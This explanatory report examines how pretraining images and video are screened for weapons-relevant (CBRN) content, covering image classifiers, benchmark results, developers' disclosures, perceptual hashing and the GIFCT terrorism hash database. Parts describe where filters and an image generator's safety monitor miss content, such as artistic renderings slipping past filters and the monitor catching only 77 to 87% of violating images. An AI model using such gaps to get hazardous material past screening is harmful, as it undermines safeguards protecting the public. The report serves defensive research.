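# Screening training images and video for weapons-relevant content: how mature the classifiers are and what they cost

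## What does it mean to screen training images and video for weapons-relevant content?

AI models learn most of what they know during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from a large collection of material called a corpus. Early corpora for language models held only text, but current ones are multimodal, meaning they combine text with images, audio and video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for example, lists web documents, text, code, images, audio and video among that model's pretraining data.

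Screening a corpus means running a program over every item before training starts and leaving out unwanted content. Here, that is content that would help somebody make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Developers can now screen text at small cost. Images and video are harder because there is an enormous amount of material, and the image filters now in use grew out of efforts to catch nudity, violence and abuse, which look nothing like a technical diagram.

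### What a multimodal corpus contains

Most training images come with text. Web pages often include "alt-text", a short description of a picture for people who cannot see it, and web crawlers can save the two together as an image-caption pair. LAION-5B, a well-known public set, has 5.85 billion of these pairs, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). The public pool of DataComp, a benchmark for data filtering, has 12.8 billion, according to *DanQing* (2026), a paper on a Chinese image-text set. Companies have larger sets, and *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) describes a private Google set of 100 billion pairs, ten times larger than any previously reported.

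Other corpora keep whole web pages, with text and pictures in their original order. In a recipe, for example, the photograph of the dough stays next to the paragraph on kneading. *OmniCorpus* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 2.2 billion such documents with 8.6 billion images, or about four per document. *MINT-1T* (2024) is a similar public set with 3.4 billion images and one trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word).

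Training images also include scanned documents. PDFs make up only about 0.6% of Common Crawl, the public web archive from which most of these sets derive, but they tend to be long, dense documents such as reports, government papers and manuals. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) started from 1.29 billion PDF files. Many of them contain text only as a picture of a page, so the text has to be extracted by optical character recognition (OCR). *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) reports that 368.8 million files went to OCR and that the finished set contains about 3 trillion tokens in 475 million documents. *A Survey of Multimodal Large Language Model from A Data-centric Perspective* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2024) also lists academic papers and books among the usual sources. Technical procedures seem likely to be more common in this part of a corpus than among holiday photographs.

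Public video datasets were small until recently. In August 2026, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues released 80 million videos (*LAION-BVD*, 2026) with a total running time of 13.5 million hours (about 1,500 years). The next largest dataset in their comparison with a known running time, InternVid, has about 760,000 hours. Half of the new dataset's videos are shorter than three and a half minutes, but about 7.5% run for half an hour or more. For their own training runs, Hochlehnert and colleagues cut a random sample of the videos at scene changes into 55 million clips and had a model describe each clip in twenty words or fewer. They also extracted 300 million still frames, so a video dataset can also supply training images.

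### Why filter before training

A developer could instead train on everything, then teach the model to refuse certain questions or try to erase the hazardous knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) starts from the finding that a little further training can quickly undo such erasure, known as "unlearning", while filtering the corpus gives more resistance. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Using medical text as a harmless stand-in, Glarou and Jaggi got more resistance than filtering alone provides by combining it with active suppression during pretraining. Their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much further training as a merely filtered one before it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model.

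There is good evidence that filtering text training data reduces a model's hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept knowledge related to biological threats out of their models and saw no loss in unrelated abilities. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic cut a model's above-chance score on a test of CBRN knowledge by a third.

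There is less evidence on images, and some of it is discouraging. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compares image generators trained on data with different shares of unsafe images and finds that filtering lowered the rate of unsafe output, but only down to a floor. A model trained on 1.49 million real web images, all of which an automatic safety model had passed as safe, still produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time. The paper's explanation is that the generator can put together unsafe scenes from individually harmless images. It is unclear how far this applies to weapons, because the paper uses "unsafe" in the ordinary sense of image moderation, and a model that can draw a shocking scene has not necessarily learned a laboratory technique. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours,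 which favours using it for weapons content.

Developers have to choose a filter before training begins. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that they may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. The paper also lists extending data curation to other modalities as an open problem.

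### How one image passes through a filter

*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset of the same name, containing 103.8 million image-text pairs, and gives an unusually full account of how they were filtered. One of its examples is a harmless picture from the web, a labelled drawing of a plant.

Software first decodes the compressed image file into a grid of pixels. Checks that need little computation can run at this point. Li and colleagues removed images less than 150 pixels high or wide, and images whose longer side was more than twice the shorter. Software then usually shrinks the image to a fixed size, which may make small lettering illegible.

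Next, a model has to turn the pixels into something that a classifier can use. It can compute an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. CLIP, the most widely used model for this, puts images and texts into the same space, so that a program can measure how well a picture matches a phrase. Alternatively, the picture can be read, either with OCR or with a vision-language model, which takes an image as input and answers in text. Reading can make a large difference. A filter with only the plant drawing's original web caption would have missed most of what the drawing teaches, because the caption mentions only that a typical plant has roots, stems and leaves. The machine-written descriptions that Aubin and colleagues collected also include the labels for nodes, internodes and buds, and two magnified insets of the root hairs.

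A classifier gives each image a score, typically between 0 and 1, for belonging to the unwanted category, and the filter drops any image that scores above a threshold the developer has chosen. Li and colleagues set theirs at 0.8 for a "not safe for work" score. That value has no special significance, and the same score from another classifier could mean something quite different. A lower threshold removes more of the unwanted images but also more of the acceptable ones.

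Some developers use several classifiers at once. Aubin and colleagues ran two public detectors and one of their own, and dropped an image if any of the three flagged it, because they preferred false alarms to misses. This removed 1.19 million images. They removed another 1.29 million that were missing from a vetted re-release of LAION. The two steps removed about 2% of the 121.1 million images that had reached the safety stage. The project began with 2.9 billion images, but most had already been removed because they were too small or not visually appealing enough. As a final check, the team looked by hand at the 100 nearest neighbours of a few known bad images and found no more bad images. This is reassuring about images that resemble the known ones, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the dataset.

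### Counting a filter's mistakes

Suppose that a corpus contains 1,000 items, that 20 of them are hazardous, and that a filter produces these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of items that are hazardous, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of hazardous items that the filter flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hazardous, here 16 of 65, or about 25%, so about three out of four items that the filter removes are harmless.

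Precision depends heavily on prevalence. On a test set of 500 hazardous and 500 harmless items, the same filter, with the same recall and false positive rate, would flag 400 of the hazardous items and 25 of the harmless ones, and its precision would rise to 94%. Many published tests use balanced sets like this, but the hazardous share of a real corpus is presumably far below 2%.

At a 5% false positive rate, screening a corpus with as many images as OmniCorpus would discard around 430 million harmless pictures.

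### A weapon, a horror, or a lesson

"Weapons-relevant" could describe an image that shows a finished weapon, the harm a weapon has done, or how to assemble one. These differ in whether they help someone build the object. With a bookcase, for example, a page from the assembly leaflet would help, but a photograph of the bookcase finished or toppled onto somebody would not.

This report covers the visual equivalent of the leaflet, which is an image or a stretch of video that shows how to carry out a step towards making or using a weapon. A news photograph of a missile on parade shows a weapon, and a photograph of the victims of an attack is disturbing, but neither explains how to do anything. An image that does give instructions need not contain a weapon or anything upsetting, and may well be dull.

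Existing filters are mostly designed to catch content other than weapons-relevant material. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a Google model for moderating images, covers sexually explicit material, violence and gore, and "dangerous content". The filters for OmniCorpus and MONET target images that are not safe for work. Hochlehnert and colleagues added no safety filter when they collected their videos, reasoning that YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion already moderate uploads. That argument is reasonable for gore but weaker for technical instruction, because platforms decide what is fit for people to watch, and a video that passes can still contain a step that a developer would not want a model to learn.

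A developer also cannot simply remove all instructional material, because it is some of the most valuable in a corpus. *Towards Text-Image Interleaved Retrieval* (2025) uses wikiHow tutorials on everyday skills because people wrote them with care and the pictures belong with the text. To get more instructional material, Li and colleagues took frames and transcripts from HowTo100M, a collection of 1.2 million instructional videos. A useful filter has to distinguish lessons by what they teach, which may depend on the surrounding page. OpenAI similarly acknowledged in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) that filtering pretraining data alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms".

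### What counts as a mature filter

A filter can perform well in a demonstration and still be far from practical use, so in this report a method is "mature" only if its developers have stated exactly which category it should catch, have labelled examples of that category, and have published a test on realistic data, and if someone has run it over a whole corpus.

Hugging Face built a classifier, unrelated to safety, to find which of its PDF files required OCR, and its published numbers let outsiders see that the classifier was mature but far from perfect. The category was clear, and the team labelled 1,620 files by whether they needed OCR, holding back a fifth for testing. On the test files, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.71 (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1). The team then set the threshold to catch as many scanned files as its computing budget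 allowed and ran the classifier on the full collection. About 14% of the labelled files needed OCR, while the classifier sent about 29% of the collection there. The labelled files may not have been a random sample, but a threshold that favours recall would be expected to produce a gap in that direction.

Each sign guards against a particular way of misjudging a filter. If the category is vague, nobody can say what counts as a mistake. A filter's measured success also depends on the labels used to judge it. *No Safe Dose* points out that a training pool with "0%" unsafe images has 0% only according to the labeller that sorted it. Testing on unrealistic data can make the wrong classifier look best. Chen and colleagues found that the classifier with the best score on synthetic documents failed to help on the real corpus.

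The fourth sign, use on a whole corpus, is hard to check from outside. Most leading labs do some basic filtering of their data, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), but they publish little about how it treats images. In 2024 OpenAI listed CBRN among the categories it filtered out of GPT-4o's data, but for its image-generation datasets it mentioned only explicit content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, which mentions a "data processing pipeline" and gives reducing personal information as its only example. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* mentions filtering the training videos for "various compliance, safety, and quality metrics" but names none of them. A lab may well have a working visual filter for weapons-relevant procedures, but readers can't tell from documents like these.

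## What can existing image filters detect?

Commonly used image filters mostly detect nudity. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared five small filters. Four detect sexual images, and three of those detect little else. The fifth, Q16, covers a wide range of upsetting or immoral content but not sex, so researchers often pair it with a nudity filter and reject an image if either one flags it.

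### How the common filters work

NudeNet has the simplest design. Its developer trained an image-recognition network from scratch, so everything it can recognise comes from its training set of about 160,000 pictures. Software, rather than people, labelled those pictures.

The other four start from CLIP, a model already trained on 400 million image-text pairs, so they need fewer training examples of their own. LAION, the organisation behind LAION-5B, added a small neural network that turns an image's CLIP embedding into a score for "not safe for work" (NSFW) content, meaning mainly nudity and sex. MultiHeaded works similarly but has five small classifiers, one each for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images.

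The safety filter in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, uses a list of 20 sensitive concepts such as "nude" and "sex". It compares each picture's CLIP embedding with these concepts and blocks the picture if the embedding is too close to any of them.

Q16 also compares pictures with text, but its developers tuned the text. They started with two sentences similar to "This image is positive" and "This image is negative", then gradually adjusted the sentences' embeddings until they best separated morally good from morally bad pictures in a labelled collection. Q16 gives a new picture the label of the closer embedding.

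Qu and colleagues used each filter's documentation and training data to work out what it covers. They sorted the results into the 11 categories of OpenAI's 2022 content policy for its image generator DALL·E.

| Filter | Training images | Categories covered |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | About 160,000, labelled automatically | Sexual |
| LAION NSFW detector | Part of the LAION-400M dataset | Sexual, harassment |
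| Stable Diffusion filter | None given | Sexual |
| MultiHeaded | 800, all AI-generated | Sexual, violence, shocking, hate, political |
| Q16 | 2,941, rated for morality | Hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, shocking, illegal activity, deception, political, health |

None of the 11 categories covers technical procedures. "Violence" includes shootings and scenes of war, and "illegal activity" includes drug use, theft and arson, but these images show people's actions rather than instructions. The category closest to laboratory biology is "public and personal health", which covers the treatment, prevention and transmission of disease. Qu and colleagues' examples include vaccination and infection control, so a filter that followed this definition would also remove a poster on hand-washing.

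### How well they work

To build a test set, Qu and colleagues searched LAION-5B for real images and Lexica, an online gallery, for AI-generated ones. They used 158 search phrases based on the category definitions. Two of them labelled each image as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge, and a third voted where the first two disagreed. After dropping the unclear images, they had 10,146, of which 4,048 were unsafe.

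The annotators' agreement was only 0.47, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They had all read the same definitions, so a good part of the disagreement must come from the categories themselves. That limits how high any filter can be expected to score. Agreement is also likely to be low when labelling weapons-relevant procedures, because annotators would need to understand the technical content as well.

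Qu and colleagues tested the five conventional filters alongside three vision-language models (VLMs): OpenAI's GPT-4V and the open models LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They gave each VLM three differently worded instructions per image and took the majority verdict. If a VLM refused to answer, they counted the image as flagged.

The table below shows F1 scores by category. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the score a filter would get by flagging every picture, calculated from the share of pictures that are unsafe.

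| Category | Share unsafe | Best conventional filter | GPT-4V | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 65% | 0.79 (Stable Diffusion) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Shocking | 52% | 0.78 (Q16) | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Illegal activity | 52% | 0.57 (Q16) | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Political | 59% | 0.60 (MultiHeaded) | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Violence | 42% | 0.65 (Q16) | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Harassment | 22% | 0.48 (Q16) | 0.68 | 0.37 |
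| Deception | 35% | 0.65 (Q16) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Self-harm | 19% | 0.48 (Q16) | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Spam | 40% | none | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Health | 36% | 0.50 (Q16) | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Hate | 16% | 0.53 (Q16) | 0.42 | 0.28 |

GPT-4V did best overall, with an F1 of 0.709. InstructBLIP scored 0.559 and LLaVA 0.549, both slightly below the 0.570 for flagging all 10,146 images. The popular combination of Q16 and NudeNet reached 0.665 on the categories they cover.

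Qu and colleagues conclude that filters are good at detecting sexual and shocking images and poor at detecting hate and self-harm. The last column is a reason for some caution about this. Nearly two thirds of the pictures in the sexual category are unsafe, so even flagging every picture gets a high F1, and the Stable Diffusion filter's F1 is no higher. The filter still has some value, since it must raise fewer false alarms than a program that flags everything. But part of the gap between categories comes from the make-up of the test set rather than from the filters.

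Qu and colleagues report error rates for hateful images, which are more informative than F1 scores. Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and flagged 17% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V missed 14% of the hateful images but flagged 43% of the harmless ones. Q16 has the higher F1, but someone who mainly wants to keep hateful images out would prefer GPT-4V.

The filter would probably discard a much smaller share of harmless images in a real corpus than the 43% it discarded in this test, because the test's harmless images came from searches for hateful material and so tend to resemble it, while most web images don't. A 43% rate would make the filter useless on a real corpus. The test is also easier than a real corpus in one way, since unsafe images are far more common in it. Because of these two differences, there is no simple way to predict the filter's performance on a real corpus from its test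 scores.

The filters also do worse on images unlike those they were trained on. The Stable Diffusion filter's F1 for sexual content fell from 0.83 on real images to 0.73 on AI-generated ones, and NudeNet's fell from 0.65 to 0.60. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on AI-generated images, scored 0.82 on generated images but 0.69 on real ones. Among the errors, Qu and colleagues found that artistic renderings often got past filters trained on real-world images. A labelled line drawing of how to assemble something is presumably even less like the images used to train these filters.

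A cheap filter can learn a new category if somebody supplies labeled examples. Qu and colleagues trained small networks on CLIP embeddings, essentially the design of LAION's detector, using 80% of their images. On the remaining 20%, the networks reached an F1 of 0.859, against 0.717 for GPT-4V. On five outside datasets, their average F1 fell to 0.752, while GPT-4V averaged 0.830. The networks had learned how each category looked in Qu and colleagues' images better than they had learned the category in general. Three of the five outside datasets seem to contain only unsafe images, so they can't be used to measure false alarms.

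All the models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier. Current VLMs would presumably beat GPT-4V, which was also too slow and expensive for a large corpus, at about 50 minutes and $20 per thousand images. The age of the small filters matters less because people still use them.

### What corpus builders use now

NVIDIA's NeMo Curator, a toolkit for preparing training data, has a built-in stage for removing NSFW images. According to NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter* documentation, the stage downloads LAION's detector, a file of about 20 megabytes, and removes every image that scores above 0.5. The detector runs only on CLIP embeddings computed by an earlier stage, so it adds little work per image. NVIDIA advises users to look at a sample of scores and adjust the threshold, but NSFW is the only category available.

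Bumble, one of the detectors that Aubin and colleagues ran over MONET, gives a graded NSFW score. Many of the images just above its threshold were harmless or only mildly unsafe, typically sculptures and paintings of nudes. For a set of 3 million web images, *CapRL++* (2026) describes grouping similar images, removing unsafe content "(e.g., violence or pornography)", and then having people check samples.

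*Xuanwu* (2026), a paper on a model for industrial content moderation, mentions a safety model that intercepts "NSFW and other violating content" and can remove about 17.2% of what the paper calls high-risk dynamic data. The description of this step doesn't list the other violations, so it is unclear whether they include weapons.

One dataset clean-up used a category that mentions weapons. LLaVA, one of the VLMs in UnsafeBench, learned to connect images and text from a pretraining set of 558,000 image-caption pairs. Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, found some toxic images in this set and searched for the rest with LlavaGuard, a guard model (a VLM that judges images against a written policy). They used nine categories, including "Weapons/Substance Abuse", and LlavaGuard flagged about 7,600 images. A language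 model, Command R+, then reviewed LlavaGuard's written verdicts and upheld 7,111 of them.

Separately, a text classifier flagged 892 captions as toxic. The image filter had also flagged the images for 472 of these captions, so Kanjula and colleagues removed 7,531 pairs in all, or 1.3% of the set. Screening only the images would have kept the other 420 pairs, which suggests that captions can reveal things a visual filter misses.

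It is hard to say how good this clean-up was, because Kanjula and colleagues did not estimate how many toxic images remain or have people check the removals, which they leave to future work. The weapons category also covers drug abuse and comes from a policy on what is acceptable to show. That policy makes an exception for educational material, so a clear, sober lesson in a hazardous technique could pass.

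Some new models have had less screening than this. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the company removed NSFW content and sensitive personal information from Beam's pretraining data. It says only that future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms". The company doesn't specify which modalities its filters covered, but Beam appears to be a text model. The report's data sections cover web pages, code, and scientific and PDF documents, and Reflection AI ran a virology test without the 172 of its 279 questions that need images.

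Beam is weak evidence about visual filters, but it does show how different NSFW filtering is from weapons filtering. Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert.

### What the large developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company used more than a billion images, including diagrams, and more than a million hours of video. OpenAI says it filtered both for quality and safety, but the summary doesn't define "safety" or mention CBRN. For illegal content, the methods it lists as possible include keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files.

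In the same document, OpenAI states that the audiovisual material was "represented in part through transcripts, captions, or metadata". A text filter can screen that part, but it will miss anything shown in a video that the text doesn't mention.

Google is somewhat more specific about its categories. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, states that filtering "may" remove pornographic content, violent content and material that violates child sexual abuse laws, in text and other modalities. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro model card lists the same categories and adds that the company filters "on a case-by-case basis". Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, which covers an image generator, lists the removal of "unsafe, violent, or low-quality images". None of these descriptions mentions CBRN.

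Vague wording is common in such documents. In August 2026 AIAL, a research group in Ireland, reviewed 39 of the EU summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. It criticised phrases such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a given method to filter illegal content, which leaves unclear whether Microsoft uses the method at all.

OpenAI's 2024 statement about CBRN filtering for GPT-4o doesn't make clear whether the filtering included images, and Anthropic has published tests of its CBRN filter only on text. None of these companies says in its documents whether it applied a CBRN filter to training images or video, though a company might have security reasons for not describing such a filter.

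Evidence of a visual filter for biological hazards is better at a later stage, when people use a finished model. Before releasing a new image generator in April 2026, OpenAI tried to make it draw things such as infographics that could help a novice produce dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI then wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). A multimodal "safety reasoning model" now checks every image entering or leaving the generator against this policy.

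This monitor is the closest to a weapons-relevant image classifier in any of these documents, because it targets instructional images as well as shocking ones. OpenAI tested it on 772 images in the hazardous category and found recall and precision "comparable" to those of its text systems, but publishes neither figure. OpenAI also doesn't mention including any harmless images in the test, which a meaningful precision figure would require.

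OpenAI does give figures for its content policies in general, from a test that used prompts designed to produce forbidden images and another model to grade the output. The monitor caught 598 of 685 violating images (87%) from the generator's standard mode, and 357 of 464 (77%) from a mode in which the generator reasons first. These figures cover areas such as sex and violence, so they are only a rough guide to the monitor's performance on biology.

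OpenAI could in principle run the same monitor over a training corpus, but it doesn't report having done so. In its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI again applies the biological policy to the generator's inputs and outputs. For the training data, it mentions only classifiers for "harmful or sensitive content", and its one example is sexual material.

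## Can databases of known harmful images help?

A developer can keep a list of images that people have already found harmful and remove any copies from the corpus, without needing a classifier such as Q16 to judge what each picture shows. Websites have long used such lists against child sexual abuse images and terrorist videos, and the matching works well. However, there seems to be no such list for weapons-relevant procedures.

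### How an image fingerprint works

A list of harmful images can store a hash of each image instead of the image itself. A hash is a short string of digits that serves as a fingerprint, and software can check whether other images have the same one.

A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, depends on every bit of a file, so it reliably identifies exact copies but no others. If someone saves a photograph again at slightly lower quality, the new version looks the same but has a completely different hash. A perceptual hash changes only a little when the picture changes a little, so it can also find resized or recompressed copies, which are very common on the web.

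Here is a simple version. Software shrinks a photograph of a loaf of bread to a grid of four by four squares and converts it to greyscale, which leaves 16 brightness values. It then writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others. Suppose that the original photograph and a smaller copy give these results:

| Picture | Hash |
|---|---|
| Original | 1100 1110 0110 0001 |
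| Smaller copy | 1100 1010 0110 0001 |

Only the sixth digit differs, perhaps because that square was close to the average brightness. The number of differing digits is called the Hamming distance, which here is 1. If the developer counts any distance up to 3 as a match, the copy matches. A photograph of a bicycle has the hash 0011 0110 1010 1101, which differs from the loaf's hash in 9 digits, so it doesn't match. A distance of 9 is about what chance would produce, since two random 16-digit binary strings differ in 8 places on average.

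Real hashes are longer. PDQ, which Facebook (now Meta) released as open-source software, produces 256 binary digits. It is the main method used by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that helps technology companies share hashes. PDQ converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it to a standard size and applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns of light and dark (GIFCT, 2021). It also gives each picture a quality score, which is zero for a featureless picture. Meta's video hash, TMK, builds on PDQ.

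The best-known perceptual hash is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft Research and Hany Farid, a professor at Dartmouth College, began developing in 2009 to find copies of child sexual abuse images. Early versions divided a black-and-white copy of the picture into squares and measured their shading, but Microsoft has never published the full design. Companies including Google, Facebook, Adobe and Discord have used PhotoDNA, and since 2015 similar methods have also worked on video frames.

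Perceptual hashes sometimes match unrelated pictures. Oliver Kuederle, in an essay on the problem, shows a photograph of a woman and a watercolour of a butterfly with similar hashes. False matches like this can add up, because comparing five billion images with a list of a million hashes involves five quadrillion pairs. A developer can tolerate them better than a police force can. Each one removes a harmless picture from the training data, whereas in a criminal investigation it could put an innocent person under suspicion.

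### The search of LAION-5B

In the main example of hash matching on a training corpus, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). Parts of this dataset had already been used to train Stable Diffusion. According to Fortune (2023), Thiel started in September 2023 after a tip-off from another researcher, who had seen suspicious keywords in the image descriptions.

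LAION-5B consists of links and captions, not image files. Thiel concentrated on links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe, and sent them to PhotoDNA for comparison with known abuse images. The matches then went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can view such images and report them to the authorities, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Thiel also used cryptographic hashes and classifiers, and searched for close neighbours of the confirmed images. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one part of the dataset, this search led from 27 PhotoDNA matches to 2,773 candidates.

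The researchers did all this without viewing any abuse images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Avoiding exposure would also be useful for weapons content, because each additional person who studies a hazardous procedure is a small risk.

404 Media reported that Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM and that outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) adds that the search covered more than 32 million entries and that the researchers considered their count "a significant undercount".

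Thiel checked only 32 million entries, about 0.5% of LAION-5B. Starting with links that a classifier had marked as unsafe made the search manageable, but the search would probably miss any abuse image the classifier had missed. Even among the entries Thiel checked, hashing could find only images already on a list.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and an older dataset, LAION-400M, while it checked them. It later published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with help from the Canadian Centre, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes abuse images. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, LAION removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset with lists of known abuse material. Jenia Jitsev, LAION's scientific lead, was careful to describe the new version as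 cleaned of suspected material known to LAION's partners. This method cannot detect material that is not on the lists.

The Stanford Internet Observatory recommends that developers check future datasets against lists of known harmful images during collection. Removing harmful images later is much harder because no central authority hosts the images in an open dataset. Removal also doesn't change models that have already trained on them.

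All of this depended on years of earlier work. The IWF began hashing abuse images in 2015, and its *All-time hash data* explains that human assessors view every image and video the IWF's analysts find and grade its severity. Anyone starting a list of weapons-relevant procedures would need assessors with technical training, and there are far fewer of those.

### Only copies match

A perceptual hash records how light and dark are arranged in a picture, not what the picture means. If two people film the same bread recipe in different kitchens, a viewer learns the same thing from both videos, but their hashes would match only by chance. The same is true of a diagram and a version redrawn in another style. A new image can't match until someone has found it and added it to the database.

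Technical documents probably cause additional problems. Two pages from a furniture manual may have similar blocks of text and white space, so they look much alike once software has shrunk them. If a publisher corrects the oven temperature on a recipe card, the hash will barely change even though the instruction is different. For extremist documents in PDF form, GIFCT's members can also share hashes of the extracted text, which avoids some of these problems.

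The recall of a hash filter therefore can't exceed the share of hazardous items that are copies of listed ones, apart from chance matches. Nobody appears to have measured this share for weapons-relevant procedures. It might be substantial if a few popular manuals contain much of the material, and very small if most of it is scattered through papers and videos that appear only once. The question has little practical importance for now, because there seems to be no public list.

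### Does the terrorism database fill the gap?

The closest thing to such a list is GIFCT's database of terrorist and violent extremist content. When a member company finds this kind of content on its platform, it can add a hash and a label to the database. Other members compare their users' uploads with the database and decide for themselves what to do about a match.

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). They represent about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. Each item has about six hashes on average, presumably because members add altered versions and use more than one hashing method. Content from a single attack in Udaipur, India, in 2022 accounts for nearly 120,000 of the hashes.

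GIFCT had 39 members at that point, and more than twenty companies and services were using the database or connecting to it. They include Google, Meta and Microsoft, which also train large AI models, but GIFCT says they mainly use it to check content from users. It doesn't mention anyone checking a training corpus against the database. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, but GIFCT doesn't list it as a user of the database.

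Whether an item qualifies depends largely on who made it. Under GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), members can add anything produced by a terrorist group on the UN Security Council's sanctions list, and content that attackers produce during certain attacks. Other content must come from a non-governmental source, carry a logo or similar mark of affiliation, come from a movement with a hate-based ideology, and call for violence. It must also be one of a few types, mainly attackers' manifestos and branded extremist publications.

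Some manuals do meet these conditions. One of the database's labels, "recruitment and instruction", includes material that instructs followers "operationally". At the end of 2025 it applied to about 140,000 hashes, or 6.29% of those with a behavioural label. The share a year earlier was 5.27%, according to GIFCT (2025). GIFCT doesn't report how much of this material is instruction rather than recruitment, or how much concerns CBRN weapons. Manifestos can also contain detailed instructions.

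But most technical sources would not qualify, however hazardous they were. A textbook diagram carries no extremist logo and doesn't call for violence, and a government weapons manual would be excluded because a government wrote it. These are serious gaps for a CBRN filter, because a procedure is equally hazardous whatever its author's politics.

GIFCT has considered widening its criteria. In its 2021 report, Erin Saltman and Tom Thorley, then two of its directors, described interviews with all its members, in which companies pointed out that bomb-making instructions are legal and normal in many forums about hunting, military training or fireworks. Saltman and Thorley worried that including such content would take the database beyond terrorism. *A Taxonomy for the Classification of Post-Organisational Violent Extremist & Terrorist Content* (Davey, Comerford and colleagues, 2021) proposed a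 separate category for "instructional material", but GIFCT's labels still combine instruction with recruitment.

### A restricted list for weapons content

AI developers could make their own list. If a specialist at one company found a hazardous diagram, the company would share its hash, and all the others could remove copies without seeing the diagram or needing a specialist, which matters because specialists are scarce. Hash matching would also mistakenly remove far less material than a classifier does. Because it takes little compute, it could run before other filters.

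GIFCT offers a model for controlling access. According to its *2023 Annual Transparency Report* (2024), governments and companies outside GIFCT can't use the database, and members must sign an information-sharing agreement and follow a code of conduct.

However, a list of the most hazardous images on the web would itself be sensitive. Someone who obtained the list and already had a large collection of images could match hashes to find the ones that experts considered dangerous. Rebuilding a picture from its hash is less of a worry. GIFCT says on its website that this is impossible, and in its 2024 report that it is "extremely difficult". Saltman and Thorley acknowledged that hashes can lead back to the original content, though their concern was the consequences for the users who had posted it. Secrecy can also fail. Microsoft kept the design of PhotoDNA private, but a leaked software library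 that implements it became available in 2021.

A trusted organisation could reduce the risk by keeping the list and checking hashes that developers send in. Thiel's search worked roughly like this, since he relied on outside services for both the matching and the confirmation. The organisation would have to handle billions of queries for each corpus, and every developer would still learn which of its own images were on the list. That seems acceptable if access is limited to a handful of large companies, but less so if it is open to anyone who asks.

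Restricting access to these databases also has a drawback, because some of the outsiders it excludes build widely used datasets. In mattmdjaga's Hugging Face thread *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a LAION member doubted that the group had access to all the exact-match hashes held by the main US clearing house for abuse images. A forum comment is weak evidence, but a volunteer project would plausibly have more trouble getting access than Google.

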